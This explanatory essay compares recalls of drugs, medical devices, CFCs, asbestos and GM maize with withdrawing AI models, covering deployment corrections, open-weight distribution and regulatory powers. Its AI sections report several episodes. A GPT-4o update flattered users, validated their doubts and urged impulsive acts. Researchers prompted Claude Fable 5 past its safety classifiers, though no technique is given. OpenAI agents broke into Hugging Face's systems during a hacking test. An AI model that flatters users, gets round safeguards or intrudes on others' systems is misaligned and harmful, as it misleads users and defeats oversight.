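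Doctors took much longer to establish the more common injuries. Robert Hoover and colleagues reported in 2011 that 33% of exposed daughters had experienced infertility by age 45, compared with 16% of unexposed women. *Exposure to Endocrine Disrupting Chemicals and Risk of Breast Cancer* describes a study of 3,650 daughters that found no increase in breast cancer, but their average age was only 38, well below the usual age of diagnosis. Later studies did find an association, which a follow-up that ended in the daughters' thirties would have missed.

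The risk of clear-cell cancer may also persist later in life. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) found higher rates among women born between 1947 and 1971, the DES years, than among women born earlier. The comparison is imprecise because most women born in those years were not exposed to DES. *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero* found no evidence that DES raises the risk of cancer in the daughters' own children, who are still fairly young.

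Doctors can't undo the exposure, but they can screen for its effects. According to *Screening for Cervical Cancer*, a review of guidelines, the American Cancer Society recommends a careful pelvic examination and yearly cell tests for exposed daughters, and Australian guidelines recommend yearly tests indefinitely. Testing may save a woman's life if it finds a cancer early, but it depends on her knowing that her mother took the drug half a century ago. Nobody knows how many women in Australia received it.

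### Recalled heart leads

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a device under the skin of the chest that stops dangerous heart rhythms with an electric shock. A lead, an insulated wire that runs through a vein, connects it to the heart. In October 2007 Medtronic stopped selling its Sprint Fidelis lead because the wires inside tended to break. By then doctors had implanted about 268,000 of them. In St. Jude Medical's Riata lead, which the company stopped selling in 2010, the wires wore through their insulation from the inside.

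A damaged lead can pick up electrical noise that the device mistakes for a dangerous rhythm, so the patient gets repeated, painful and unnecessary shocks. The lead can also fail to deliver a shock the patient needs.

*Transvenous Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillator (ICD) Lead Performance*, a meta-analysis, counted 1,265 failures over 136,509 lead-years of use, or 0.93 per 100 lead-years. Fidelis leads failed at about 2.2 per 100 lead-years, Riata leads at about 1.2, and types that had not been recalled at less than 0.5. Most of the studies followed patients for only two or three years, so they provide little evidence about how leads fail after longer use.

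Removing a lead is dangerous because scar tissue gradually binds it to the vein and the heart. The surgeon may tear either one while cutting the lead free, often with powered tools. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads*, a review of the published evidence, describes a series of Fidelis extractions by Parkash and colleagues in which 8.1% of patients had major complications and one died. At another centre, Brunner and colleagues had one death among 121 Riata extractions and one among 308 Fidelis extractions, or about 0.5% overall. In a study of patients with congenital heart disease, surgeons removed 143 leads with no deaths, but 4.3% of cases had major complications, according to *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillators in congenital heart disease*.

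In 1,000 patients with working Fidelis leads, removing every lead would cause about 40 to 80 major complications and perhaps five deaths within weeks. Leaving the leads in would result in about 22 failures a year, most of them not fatal. If the failure rate stayed constant, about 20% of the leads would fail within ten years (1 − e^(−0.22)). Waiting would therefore spare about four in five patients an operation during that time.

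The choice between removing the leads and waiting depends on how often a failure is fatal. If 1 failure in 50 were fatal, an invented figure, waiting would cause 0.44 deaths a year among the 1,000 patients, and these would take about 11 years to equal the five deaths from removal. If 1 failure in 10 were fatal, it would take just over two years. This comparison leaves out the risk of operating on leads that fail later, which counts against waiting, and the chance that a replacement lead also fails, which counts in favour of waiting.

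Medtronic therefore advised doctors to leave working leads alone and set the device to sound an alarm at signs of trouble. It later released software that could detect many failing leads earlier, and doctors could load it into a device without surgery. In March 2009 the company reported 13 deaths that might be linked to Fidelis leads, including four during attempts to remove a lead. The total is probably too low, since doctors might easily attribute a sudden death in such a patient to heart disease.

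The advice didn't suit every patient. Some depended on the lead for every heartbeat, so a sudden break could kill them. Others needed surgery anyway because the device's battery was running down. The choice was harder for young patients, because they had more years in which the lead could fail and leads become harder to remove over time. *Managing patients with advisory defibrillator leads* warns that the published risks of extraction are based largely on leads that had been in place for much less time than the recalled ones.

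Surgeons can also leave the faulty lead in place and put a new one beside it. In the series by Parkash and colleagues, surgeons formally extracted 248 Fidelis leads, abandoned 51 after simple pulling failed, and left 169 without trying to remove them. According to the review, such studies often don't explain why one patient's lead was removed and another's wasn't. The low completion rate, which would be a failure in a car recall, mostly reflected reasonable medical advice.

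### CFC-11 and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans, refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam. The gases drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which helps destroy ozone. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet light, which causes skin cancer and cataracts. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out CFCs.

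Nobody can collect a gas once it has mixed into the atmosphere. The only remedy is to wait, and a short calculation gives the length of the wait. If M is the amount of a gas in the atmosphere, and natural processes remove a fixed fraction 1/τ of it each year, then

dM/dt = −M/τ, so the share remaining after t years = e^(−t/τ)

The constant τ is called the lifetime, and for CFC-11, one of the main CFCs, it is about 52 years.

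| Years after release | Share of CFC-11 remaining |
|---|---|
| 10 | 83% |
| 25 | 62% |
| 50 | 38% |
| 100 | 15% |
| 200 | 2% |

CFC-11 has an atmospheric lifetime of 52 years, after which 37% of the gas released is still in the air. Half is gone after 36 years, so nearly half of the CFC-11 that reached the air in 1987 was still there in 2026.

The concentration of CFC-11 has fallen more slowly than the formula predicts. Between 1994 and 2020 it fell from about 268 to 224 parts per trillion, so 84% remained. If all emissions had stopped in 1994, 61% would have remained. Much of the difference comes from gas still leaking out of products made before the phase-out. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025) mentions building insulation and landfills as places where the banned chemicals persist.

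The ozone layer will therefore take most of this century to recover. If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 international scientific assessment cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. In its account of the 2026 ozone hole, NASA expected the Antarctic recovery somewhat later, by the 2070s (Cassella, 2026, *NASA Confirms*).

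Some new emissions are legal because the treaty exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators assumed only 0.5% of this material would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) argues that the exemption is now delaying recovery. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), these emissions and space debris could delay it by up to a decade.

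### Asbestos left in buildings

Asbestos in a building doesn't decay within the occupants' lifetimes. Builders used the mineral for fireproofing and insulation for most of the twentieth century. Its fibres can cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, usually 30 years or more after someone breathes them in. Britain banned the last type in 1999, but about 5,000 people there still die each year from past exposure. Hundreds of thousands of workplaces, schools and hospitals still contain the material.

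British law doesn't generally require owners to remove asbestos from their buildings. Whoever is responsible for a non-domestic building must find out where the asbestos is, record it, check its condition and warn anyone who might drill into it. Asbestos in good condition can stay, because the fibres in an intact board pose little danger and ripping the board out can release them. Damaged material has to be repaired, sealed or removed.

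The policy relies on records staying accurate for decades, through changes of owner and tenant. An electrician who never sees the register may cut through a ceiling panel that contains asbestos. The material also gets damaged as buildings age. In 2022 a parliamentary committee recommended removing all asbestos from public and commercial buildings within 40 years, but the government declined to set a deadline. Its main worry was that a deadline would increase removal work and expose more workers. That is a good argument against removing all asbestos quickly, but a weaker one against removing it during refurbishment.

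### StarLink maize

StarLink, a genetically modified maize from Aventis CropScience, contained Cry9C, a bacterial protein that kills caterpillars. The protein broke down slowly in digestion tests, and the EPA could not rule out that it would cause allergies, so in 1998 the agency approved StarLink only for animal feed and industrial use. Farmers had to keep the crop separate and leave a 660-foot (200-metre) buffer between it and other maize.

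American farmers planted about 350,000 acres of StarLink maize in 2000, less than half of one percent of the country's maize crop. In September a coalition of campaign groups announced that a laboratory had found StarLink DNA in taco shells from a supermarket. Kraft recalled the shells within days, and recalls by other companies eventually brought the total to about 300 products.

The StarLink fields would have produced about 48 million bushels of maize at average yields. In March 2001 Aventis estimated that about 430 million bushels in storage contained some StarLink, roughly nine times as much, though part of this was probably from the 1999 harvest. Pollen had blown into neighbouring fields, and some farmers said that nobody had told them about the restrictions. Grain elevators, which store the harvest of many farms together, mixed a small amount of StarLink into a lot of ordinary maize.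 Japan and South Korea, two large customers, found StarLink in their imports.

Aventis gave up its licence to sell the seed in October 2000. The company and the US Department of Agriculture arranged to buy that year's crop and divert it to feed and industrial use. Mills and elevators began testing truckloads with paper strips that change colour when Cry9C is present. The protein also turned up in seed that other companies were preparing to sell, so in 2001 the department offered to buy contaminated seed before farmers could plant it.

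More than 1% of the samples that growers and grain handlers submitted for testing in 2003 still contained traces of the protein. The FDA recommended testing until 2008, when it accepted the EPA's conclusion that the protein had practically disappeared from the food supply. The recall worked in the end, but removing a crop grown on a small fraction of the country's fields took over seven years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

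StarLink may not have harmed anyone's health. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention examined 28 people whose reported symptoms fitted an allergic reaction, and found no antibodies to Cry9C in the blood samples it tested, though the test was new and could have missed some allergies. Farmers still lost money because buyers paid less for American maize.

Maize was an easy crop to recall, because it rarely survives in the wild and most American farmers buy fresh seed every year. To see why this matters, suppose that a recall removes a share c of the plants and that the rest multiply by a factor R each season. After t seasons the share of the original population is

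(1 − c)·R^t

Suppose a recall removes 99% of the plants, and each remaining plant leaves an average of R plants the next season. If R is 0.5, the remaining 1% falls below 0.01% of the original population within seven seasons. If R is 2, the population returns to its original size in just under seven seasons, so a recall with a 99% completion rate only delays the spread. The same arithmetic applies to anything that people or machines keep copying, including the published weights of an AI model.

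Creeping bentgrass, a golf-course grass, is much harder to eradicate because it is perennial, has tiny seeds and crosses with wild relatives. In 2003 companies grew a herbicide-resistant version in central Oregon, and wind carried its pollen and seeds beyond the fields. In 2006, three years after the companies stopped growing it, María Zapiola and colleagues tested bentgrass plants in the surrounding area. They found the resistance gene in 62% of them, although the companies had been trying to remove the escaped plants.

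### Reducing harm without retrieving anything

The CFC phase-out is strong evidence that countries can prevent harm from a product even when they cannot retrieve it. Nobody removed CFC-11 from the air, but the treaty prevented enormous harm because countries stopped adding more.

Adding new emissions to the earlier calculation shows why. If emissions continue at E units a year, then

dM/dt = E − M/τ, so M(t) = Eτ + (M₀ − Eτ)·e^(−t/τ)

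M₀ is the amount at the start. The total falls as soon as E drops below M₀/τ, which for CFC-11 means below about 1.9% of the amount already in the air. Starting from 100 units:

| Emissions per year | Amount in the air after 50 years |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38 |
| 0.5 | 54 |
| 2 | 102 |
| 4 | 167 |

Cutting emissions from 4 units a year to 0.5 leaves 113 fewer units in the air after 50 years, which is more than the air held at the start. So if people would otherwise keep releasing the product, a ban can achieve more than retrieving everything already in the air.

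Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* reports that countries have phased out more than 99% of the ozone-depleting substances controlled by the Montreal Protocol. The amount of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the ozone hole appeared. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compares the pattern of ozone recovery across months and altitudes with the pattern that climate models predict from the fall in these substances. The match was too close for natural variation to explain, at 95% confidence.

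The ozone hole can still be large in a single year. The 2026 hole reached 27.1 million square kilometres, the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to NOAA (2026), because a powerful ring of winds kept the Antarctic stratosphere cold. It would have been perhaps 3.5 million square kilometres larger if levels of ozone-depleting chemicals had been the same as in 2000.

The number of injuries prevented is less certain, because estimating it requires a comparison with a hypothetical world in which CFC use was never controlled. In 2020 the EPA estimated that the treaty would prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million skin cancer deaths among Americans born between 1890 and 2100. Even if the true figures were a tenth of those, the benefit would far exceed that of any recall described so far.

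Retrieving CFCs would have helped too, but much less. Some remain in old foam and equipment, where people could still collect and destroy them. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that letting these CFCs leak would delay the recovery of the ozone hole by about six years.

Products that are not retrieved continue to cause harm, but most of the harm may come from future sales, which a withdrawal can still prevent. The FDA's warning about DES came too late for the daughters already exposed, but it protected those whose mothers became pregnant afterwards. Britain's asbestos ban similarly stopped builders from adding to the asbestos that owners now have to manage.

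Ending the supply of CFCs helped the ozone layer so much because the gases break down by themselves and each extra tonne adds to the damage. It also helped that only a few companies made CFCs and that they had substitutes to sell. Many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases, however, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut back the worst of those too. Regulators have much less control over a product that multiplies without its maker, because it keeps spreading after the maker stops supplying it.

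A ban on production also needs continued monitoring. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2010. Other researchers traced much of the new gas to eastern China, and the Chinese government stepped up inspections. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their earlier level, but more than a third of the gas emitted in those years will still be in the air in the 2060s.

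## AI models run on the developer's servers

When someone asks ChatGPT a question, the text travels to a data centre, where an AI model computes a reply. The user receives only the reply, not the model. ChatGPT runs on closed-weight models, which people can reach only through servers controlled by the developer (here OpenAI) or its partners. These models are easier to withdraw than most products because the developer can change them or cut off access for everyone at once.

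One change on the developer's servers ends the supply of a model and reaches every existing user, so a market withdrawal also works as a recall. The developer doesn't have to trace owners or wait for parts. It also doesn't need users to accept an update, whereas a car's owner may refuse a repair even when it is sent over a wireless connection.

In the simple model of averted harm, the completion rate c is then practically 1, and the share of harm averted becomes L / (D + L). This share depends almost entirely on how soon someone notices the fault and decides to act. If a faulty update would otherwise have stayed in use for 90 days, stopping it after five days averts 85/90 of the harm, or 94%, while stopping it after 45 days averts half.

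### Limits, rollbacks and removal

A developer can often deal with a problem without switching the model off. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, list five kinds of measure that a developer can take after release and can combine as needed:

| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block people who have misused the model, or keep it open only to approved customers |
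| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour, or the number of applications that run on the model |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter out dangerous replies, or train the model to refuse certain tasks |
| Limits on uses | Forbid high-stakes uses, or cut the model off from the web and other software |
| Shutdown | Remove the model from the market, disconnect the power, or delete the model |

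Developers can also roll back a model by replacing the current version with an earlier one. Users lose the new version but still have a working product. A rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so a developer that is unsure which versions have the fault may have to remove several.

Developers can more easily take milder measures as a precaution, because fewer people lose something they rely on, but these measures are less certain to work. For example, training a model to refuse a task makes it less likely to do the task but doesn't remove the ability. In a hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, attackers get past a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping the model available only to trusted customers, but the attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it removes the model for everyone.

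O'Brien and colleagues divide the response into four stages adapted from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. One of their examples involves a model that might help someone design a biological weapon.

During preparation, the company decides what evidence would make it act, such as signs that a user has designed a dangerous new pathogen, and who may order a restriction. Any worker on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that AI companies consider sharing authority similarly. Contracts should tell customers that the company may restrict the model, and customers who use it for safety-critical work need a fallback, such as an older model or human staff.

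Developers monitor a model by testing it repeatedly, checking requests and replies automatically, and following the news and reports from users and outside researchers. Staff have to separate real incidents from false alarms. Some responses need to be automatic, because a filter has to block a pathogen design before the user receives it.

If the evidence reaches the threshold, the company begins the execution stage. It calls an emergency meeting, informs the authorities and other developers, restricts the model to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to the previous model. In the recovery stage, it looks for the cause, tests a fix, restores the service and revises its plans.

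This is a proposal, and its scenarios are fictional, so it doesn't show how well companies would carry out the plan. O'Brien and colleagues expect commercial pressure to discourage companies from following it, since a company that removes its model may lose customers to a less careful competitor. They mention two chatbots that companies removed quickly. Microsoft shut down Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because it was producing offensive messages. In 2022, Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, which invented scientific facts, after three days, but left the model's weights available for download. Neither chatbot had been available long enough for many customers to build products on it.

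The developer also needs control over every copy of the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer some developers' models to their own cloud customers, and a partner that holds the weights has to cooperate in a shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to be careful about such arrangements. Their framework excludes open-weight models because nobody could enforce most of these restrictions on them.

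### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

The fault came from how OpenAI trained the update. Developers train chatbots partly by scoring their replies and adjusting the model to produce more replies that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The company believes that this and several other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

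OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers who tried the model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The company released the update based on the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

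Unlike a rare drug injury, GPT-4o's flattery showed up in ordinary conversations, so a larger trial would probably not have helped. The trial measured whether people liked the replies, and people often like being flattered.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports of excessive flattery, including support for delusions and destructive ideas. Late that night OpenAI reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company was trying not to introduce new faults.

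OpenAI took about three days to recognise that an update had made GPT‑4o sycophantic, and another two to reverse it. General Motors took more than a decade to recall its ignition switches. But a chatbot update reaches people far faster than a new car does. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first notice about the rollback, puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. If all of them had used the new version for four days, that would come to about 5.5 million user-years, as much as a product with a million owners gets in five and a half years. The real figure is lower, because many of these people don't open ChatGPT every day.

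OpenAI's accounts contain no estimate of how many people the update harmed. Users quickly noticed that the model praised almost everything they wrote, but a subtler fault could last much longer. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice to a few patients, their doctors would probably blame any harm on the disease, much as doctors missed that Vioxx was causing heart attacks.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

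OpenAI made its own decision about GPT-4o, but in June 2026 the US government forced a withdrawal for the first time when it restricted two models from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share an underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Only a small group of trusted partners could use Mythos, for defensive work. Fable was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and replies that look dangerous.

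On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities despite the model's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the government that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Nolan notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

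Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to take the model down. At 5:21 pm Washington time, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that the letter, which gave no reason, forbade the company to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

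The order barred foreigners from using the models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. It did not bar Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm, less than five hours after the letter arrived and three days after the release. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

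On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable became available again on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

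In the terms of O'Brien and colleagues, Anthropic began with a shutdown, moved to a list of approved users, and ended with a limit on capabilities and an older model as a fallback. The shutdown might have been unnecessary if the new classifier had been ready on 12 June.

### Two accounts of the danger

The government's account comes mostly from David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and unnamed officials. Anthropic's comes from its own posts and unnamed people close to the company.

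| | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release | Anthropic should have waited for a new government body that was to review such models. | The company told the government several times about the planned release, and the government did not object. |
| Before the order | Officials asked the company for hours to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. | Officials called at 1 pm, set a deadline of 90 minutes and gave no details of the threat. |
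| The danger | The bypass unlocked dangerous abilities for cyberattacks. | The bypass was narrow, and other models could produce the same results. |
| The order | It was a last resort. | It was a misunderstanding, and an excessive response to a minor finding. |

The two sides give different accounts of Friday's talks. Axios quotes an official who describes hours of talks early that day, whereas Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat* reports that, according to a person close to Anthropic, officials first contacted Amodei around noon. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the order. Relations were already bad because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court over limits on the military use of its models. Sacks denied that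 this dispute was related to the order.

Anthropic published more evidence than the government did. The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and all eight models Anthropic tested on it could reproduce the exploit.

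These tests suggest the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. They don't show what else a determined attacker could have got from Fable with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart, but it was testing its own product and had a strong commercial interest in the answer.

Some outsiders supported the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 100 security experts and technology executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. Anthropic reports that the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre judged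 both the old and new safeguards extremely strong.

Fortune (2026) reports that the comparison with other models did not persuade the officials. They may have had information they did not publish. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though the report didn't explain the basis for the suspicion. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

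Much of the dispute depends on whether attackers had a substitute. If Kimi K2.7 and other models could do the same work, attackers could switch to them, and the suspension prevented almost no harm while depriving defenders of a useful tool. If the bypass could have unlocked abilities that only Fable and Mythos had, even a few days of access might have been dangerous, and it was reasonable to suspend access before investigating. The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on the results in Amazon's report, but it can't show what else the technique might have achieved.

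The end of the suspension also doesn't settle whether the withdrawal was warranted. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. The government can describe this outcome as the repair it had asked for, while Anthropic can describe it as a small adjustment that ended an unnecessary shutdown. The case does show how fast a developer can withdraw a model.

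Developers and governments also had no agreed scale for grading such a bypass, comparable to the FDA's Class I to Class III for recalls. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would score a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easily people can find it. A bypass that yields only what other models already offer would score low on the first criterion. A shared scale might have shortened the argument of 12 June, but the two sides would still have had to agree on the facts.

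The suspension was easier for users than most future ones will be. Fable had been out for only three days, so few customers depended on it, and they could go back to the older models. But a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it, and several French politicians took the episode as a warning about relying on technology that another country can switch off.

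### Who can order a model off the market

US law gives no agency a general power to recall an AI model as a dangerous product. The government instead used export controls, which regulate who may receive a technology. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on AI and computer chips, explains that the Commerce Department can notify a company by private letter that it needs a licence. The rules on "deemed exports" extend this requirement to sharing the technology with foreigners inside the United States. According to Nolan, the government had never before used these powers to halt a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

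Export controls are poorly suited to product safety. The order would have left an American free to misuse Fable and stopped a German hospital from using it to secure its network. It became a worldwide shutdown only because Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises developers to consider whether they need controls to check nationality. A developer with such controls could respond to a similar order by cutting off only foreigners.

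The order also took effect at once, whereas the FDA must usually offer a company a hearing before it withdraws a drug's approval. Acting without a hearing first saves time if the danger is real, but it removes a chance to catch a mistake. Anthropic accepted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided it does so through a transparent statutory process based on technical facts.

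The EU's AI Act counts disabling an AI system as a recall. It defines a withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, much as EU law does for consumer products. The developer of a closed-weight model would achieve both by cutting off access to it.

These definitions cover AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. Article 93 separately covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into such products. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict the supply of a model, withdraw it or recall it. Before that, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. National authorities can order the withdrawal or recall of most other AI systems that present a risk, and the company has at most 15 working days to comply.

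The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). However, the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The Commission has started by requesting information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests in late August. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The requests also show what the Commission expects of providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for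 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

All these steps gather information, and by early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly ordered the withdrawal or recall of any general-purpose model. On 2 December, the EU began enforcing a ban on the sale and use of AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the same day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services. An app that runs on its maker's servers is easy to disable once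 an authority has identified the maker, but a copy on someone's own computer will keep working.

### What switching off cannot undo

Disabling a model does not retract the replies it has already given. A programmer may have built code it generated into a product, and a company may have trained another model on its output. When OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, some users may already have left a job or stopped a treatment with the model's encouragement.

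Anthropic keeps data from Fable's customers for 30 days so that it can investigate bypasses. It could search those records for users who had used a bypass before the company blocked it, then close their accounts or warn likely victims. But it could not take back what the users had learned, and it would have no record of what they did with it afterwards.

A model can also act on other people's computers. Companies increasingly run AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves. During a test of their hacking abilities in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Switching the agents off afterwards could prevent further attacks, but it could not reverse the break-in. A model may therefore do harm before it goes on sale, even if the company could withdraw it instantly.

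The developer also loses control of a model if someone steals its weights. The thief can copy them to other servers, remove the safeguards and keep using the model after the developer shuts down its own copy. O'Brien and colleagues describe such a theft as irreversible and suggest that developers consider automatic responses, because a person might react too slowly. Once the stolen weights have spread, the model is as hard to recall as if the developer had published them.

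## Open-weight models, which no one can take back

Meta, OpenAI, the French company Mistral and most of the leading Chinese developers have published the weights of some of their models, which anyone can download and run on their own or rented computers. The developers cannot switch those copies off.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company reversed an update that made GPT-4o flatter users within days of releasing it. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025 that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. If that model had turned out to have a serious fault, OpenAI could have stopped offering it and published a better one, but the existing copies would have kept working.

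### How the copies spread

Most people get weights from Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models there by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942 million of these and Meta's Llama for 476 million. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025.

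Lambert and Brand count every request for a model's files, while Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day. A program that fetches the same model 50 times in a day could therefore add 50 to the first total and one to the second.

Neither total shows how many copies exist. Automatic testing software downloads some models repeatedly without really using them, while a company can download a model once, keep it on its own servers and offer it to a million customers. A toaster company that announces a recall at least knows how many toasters it sold, but the developer of an open-weight model knows neither how many copies exist nor who has them.

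People also publish derivative models, made by modifying or further training the original. Alibaba said in April 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 of these from Qwen. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. They miss many derivatives because they rely on a label that the uploader fills in and exclude models with five or fewer downloads. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of family trees among about 2 million models on Hugging Face, found that derivatives often carry looser licences than the models they came from, sometimes in breach of the original terms.

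Users can also remove a developer's safeguards much more easily from an open-weight model than from a closed one, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

The table shows what each party can still do once a copy exists.

| Where the copy is | Developer | Hosting site | Cloud company | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original page | Delete the page and offer a safer model | Remove the files or restrict who can get them | Stop offering the model to customers | Order a known company to stop supplying it |
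| Mirrors and peer-to-peer networks | Send copyright complaints | Remove mirrors on its own site | Refuse to host mirrors | Penalise distributors it can identify |
| Private storage | Sue a known user who breaks the licence | Nothing | Close a customer's account, if it learns what the customer is running | Order a known owner to delete the copy |
| Derivative models | Enforce the licence, if it has the right terms | Remove those it can trace to the original | Refuse to run those it recognises | The same as for the original, once someone proves the connection |

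Peer-to-peer networks are the hardest to close because users' computers send files directly to each other, so there is no central server to shut down. In December 2023, Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7B through one of these networks, BitTorrent. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, used this example in a 2024 report on open weights to explain why removing a model from Hugging Face may not stop its distribution.

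Cloud companies have more influence over large models than small ones. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model at the time, took at least eight specialised chips, which together cost about $200,000, excluding servers. Most people who want to use such a model must rent hardware or use someone else's service. But many smaller models run on a personal computer, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the individual weights) account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. A ban on cloud services would therefore affect the most capable models but miss most downloaded copies.

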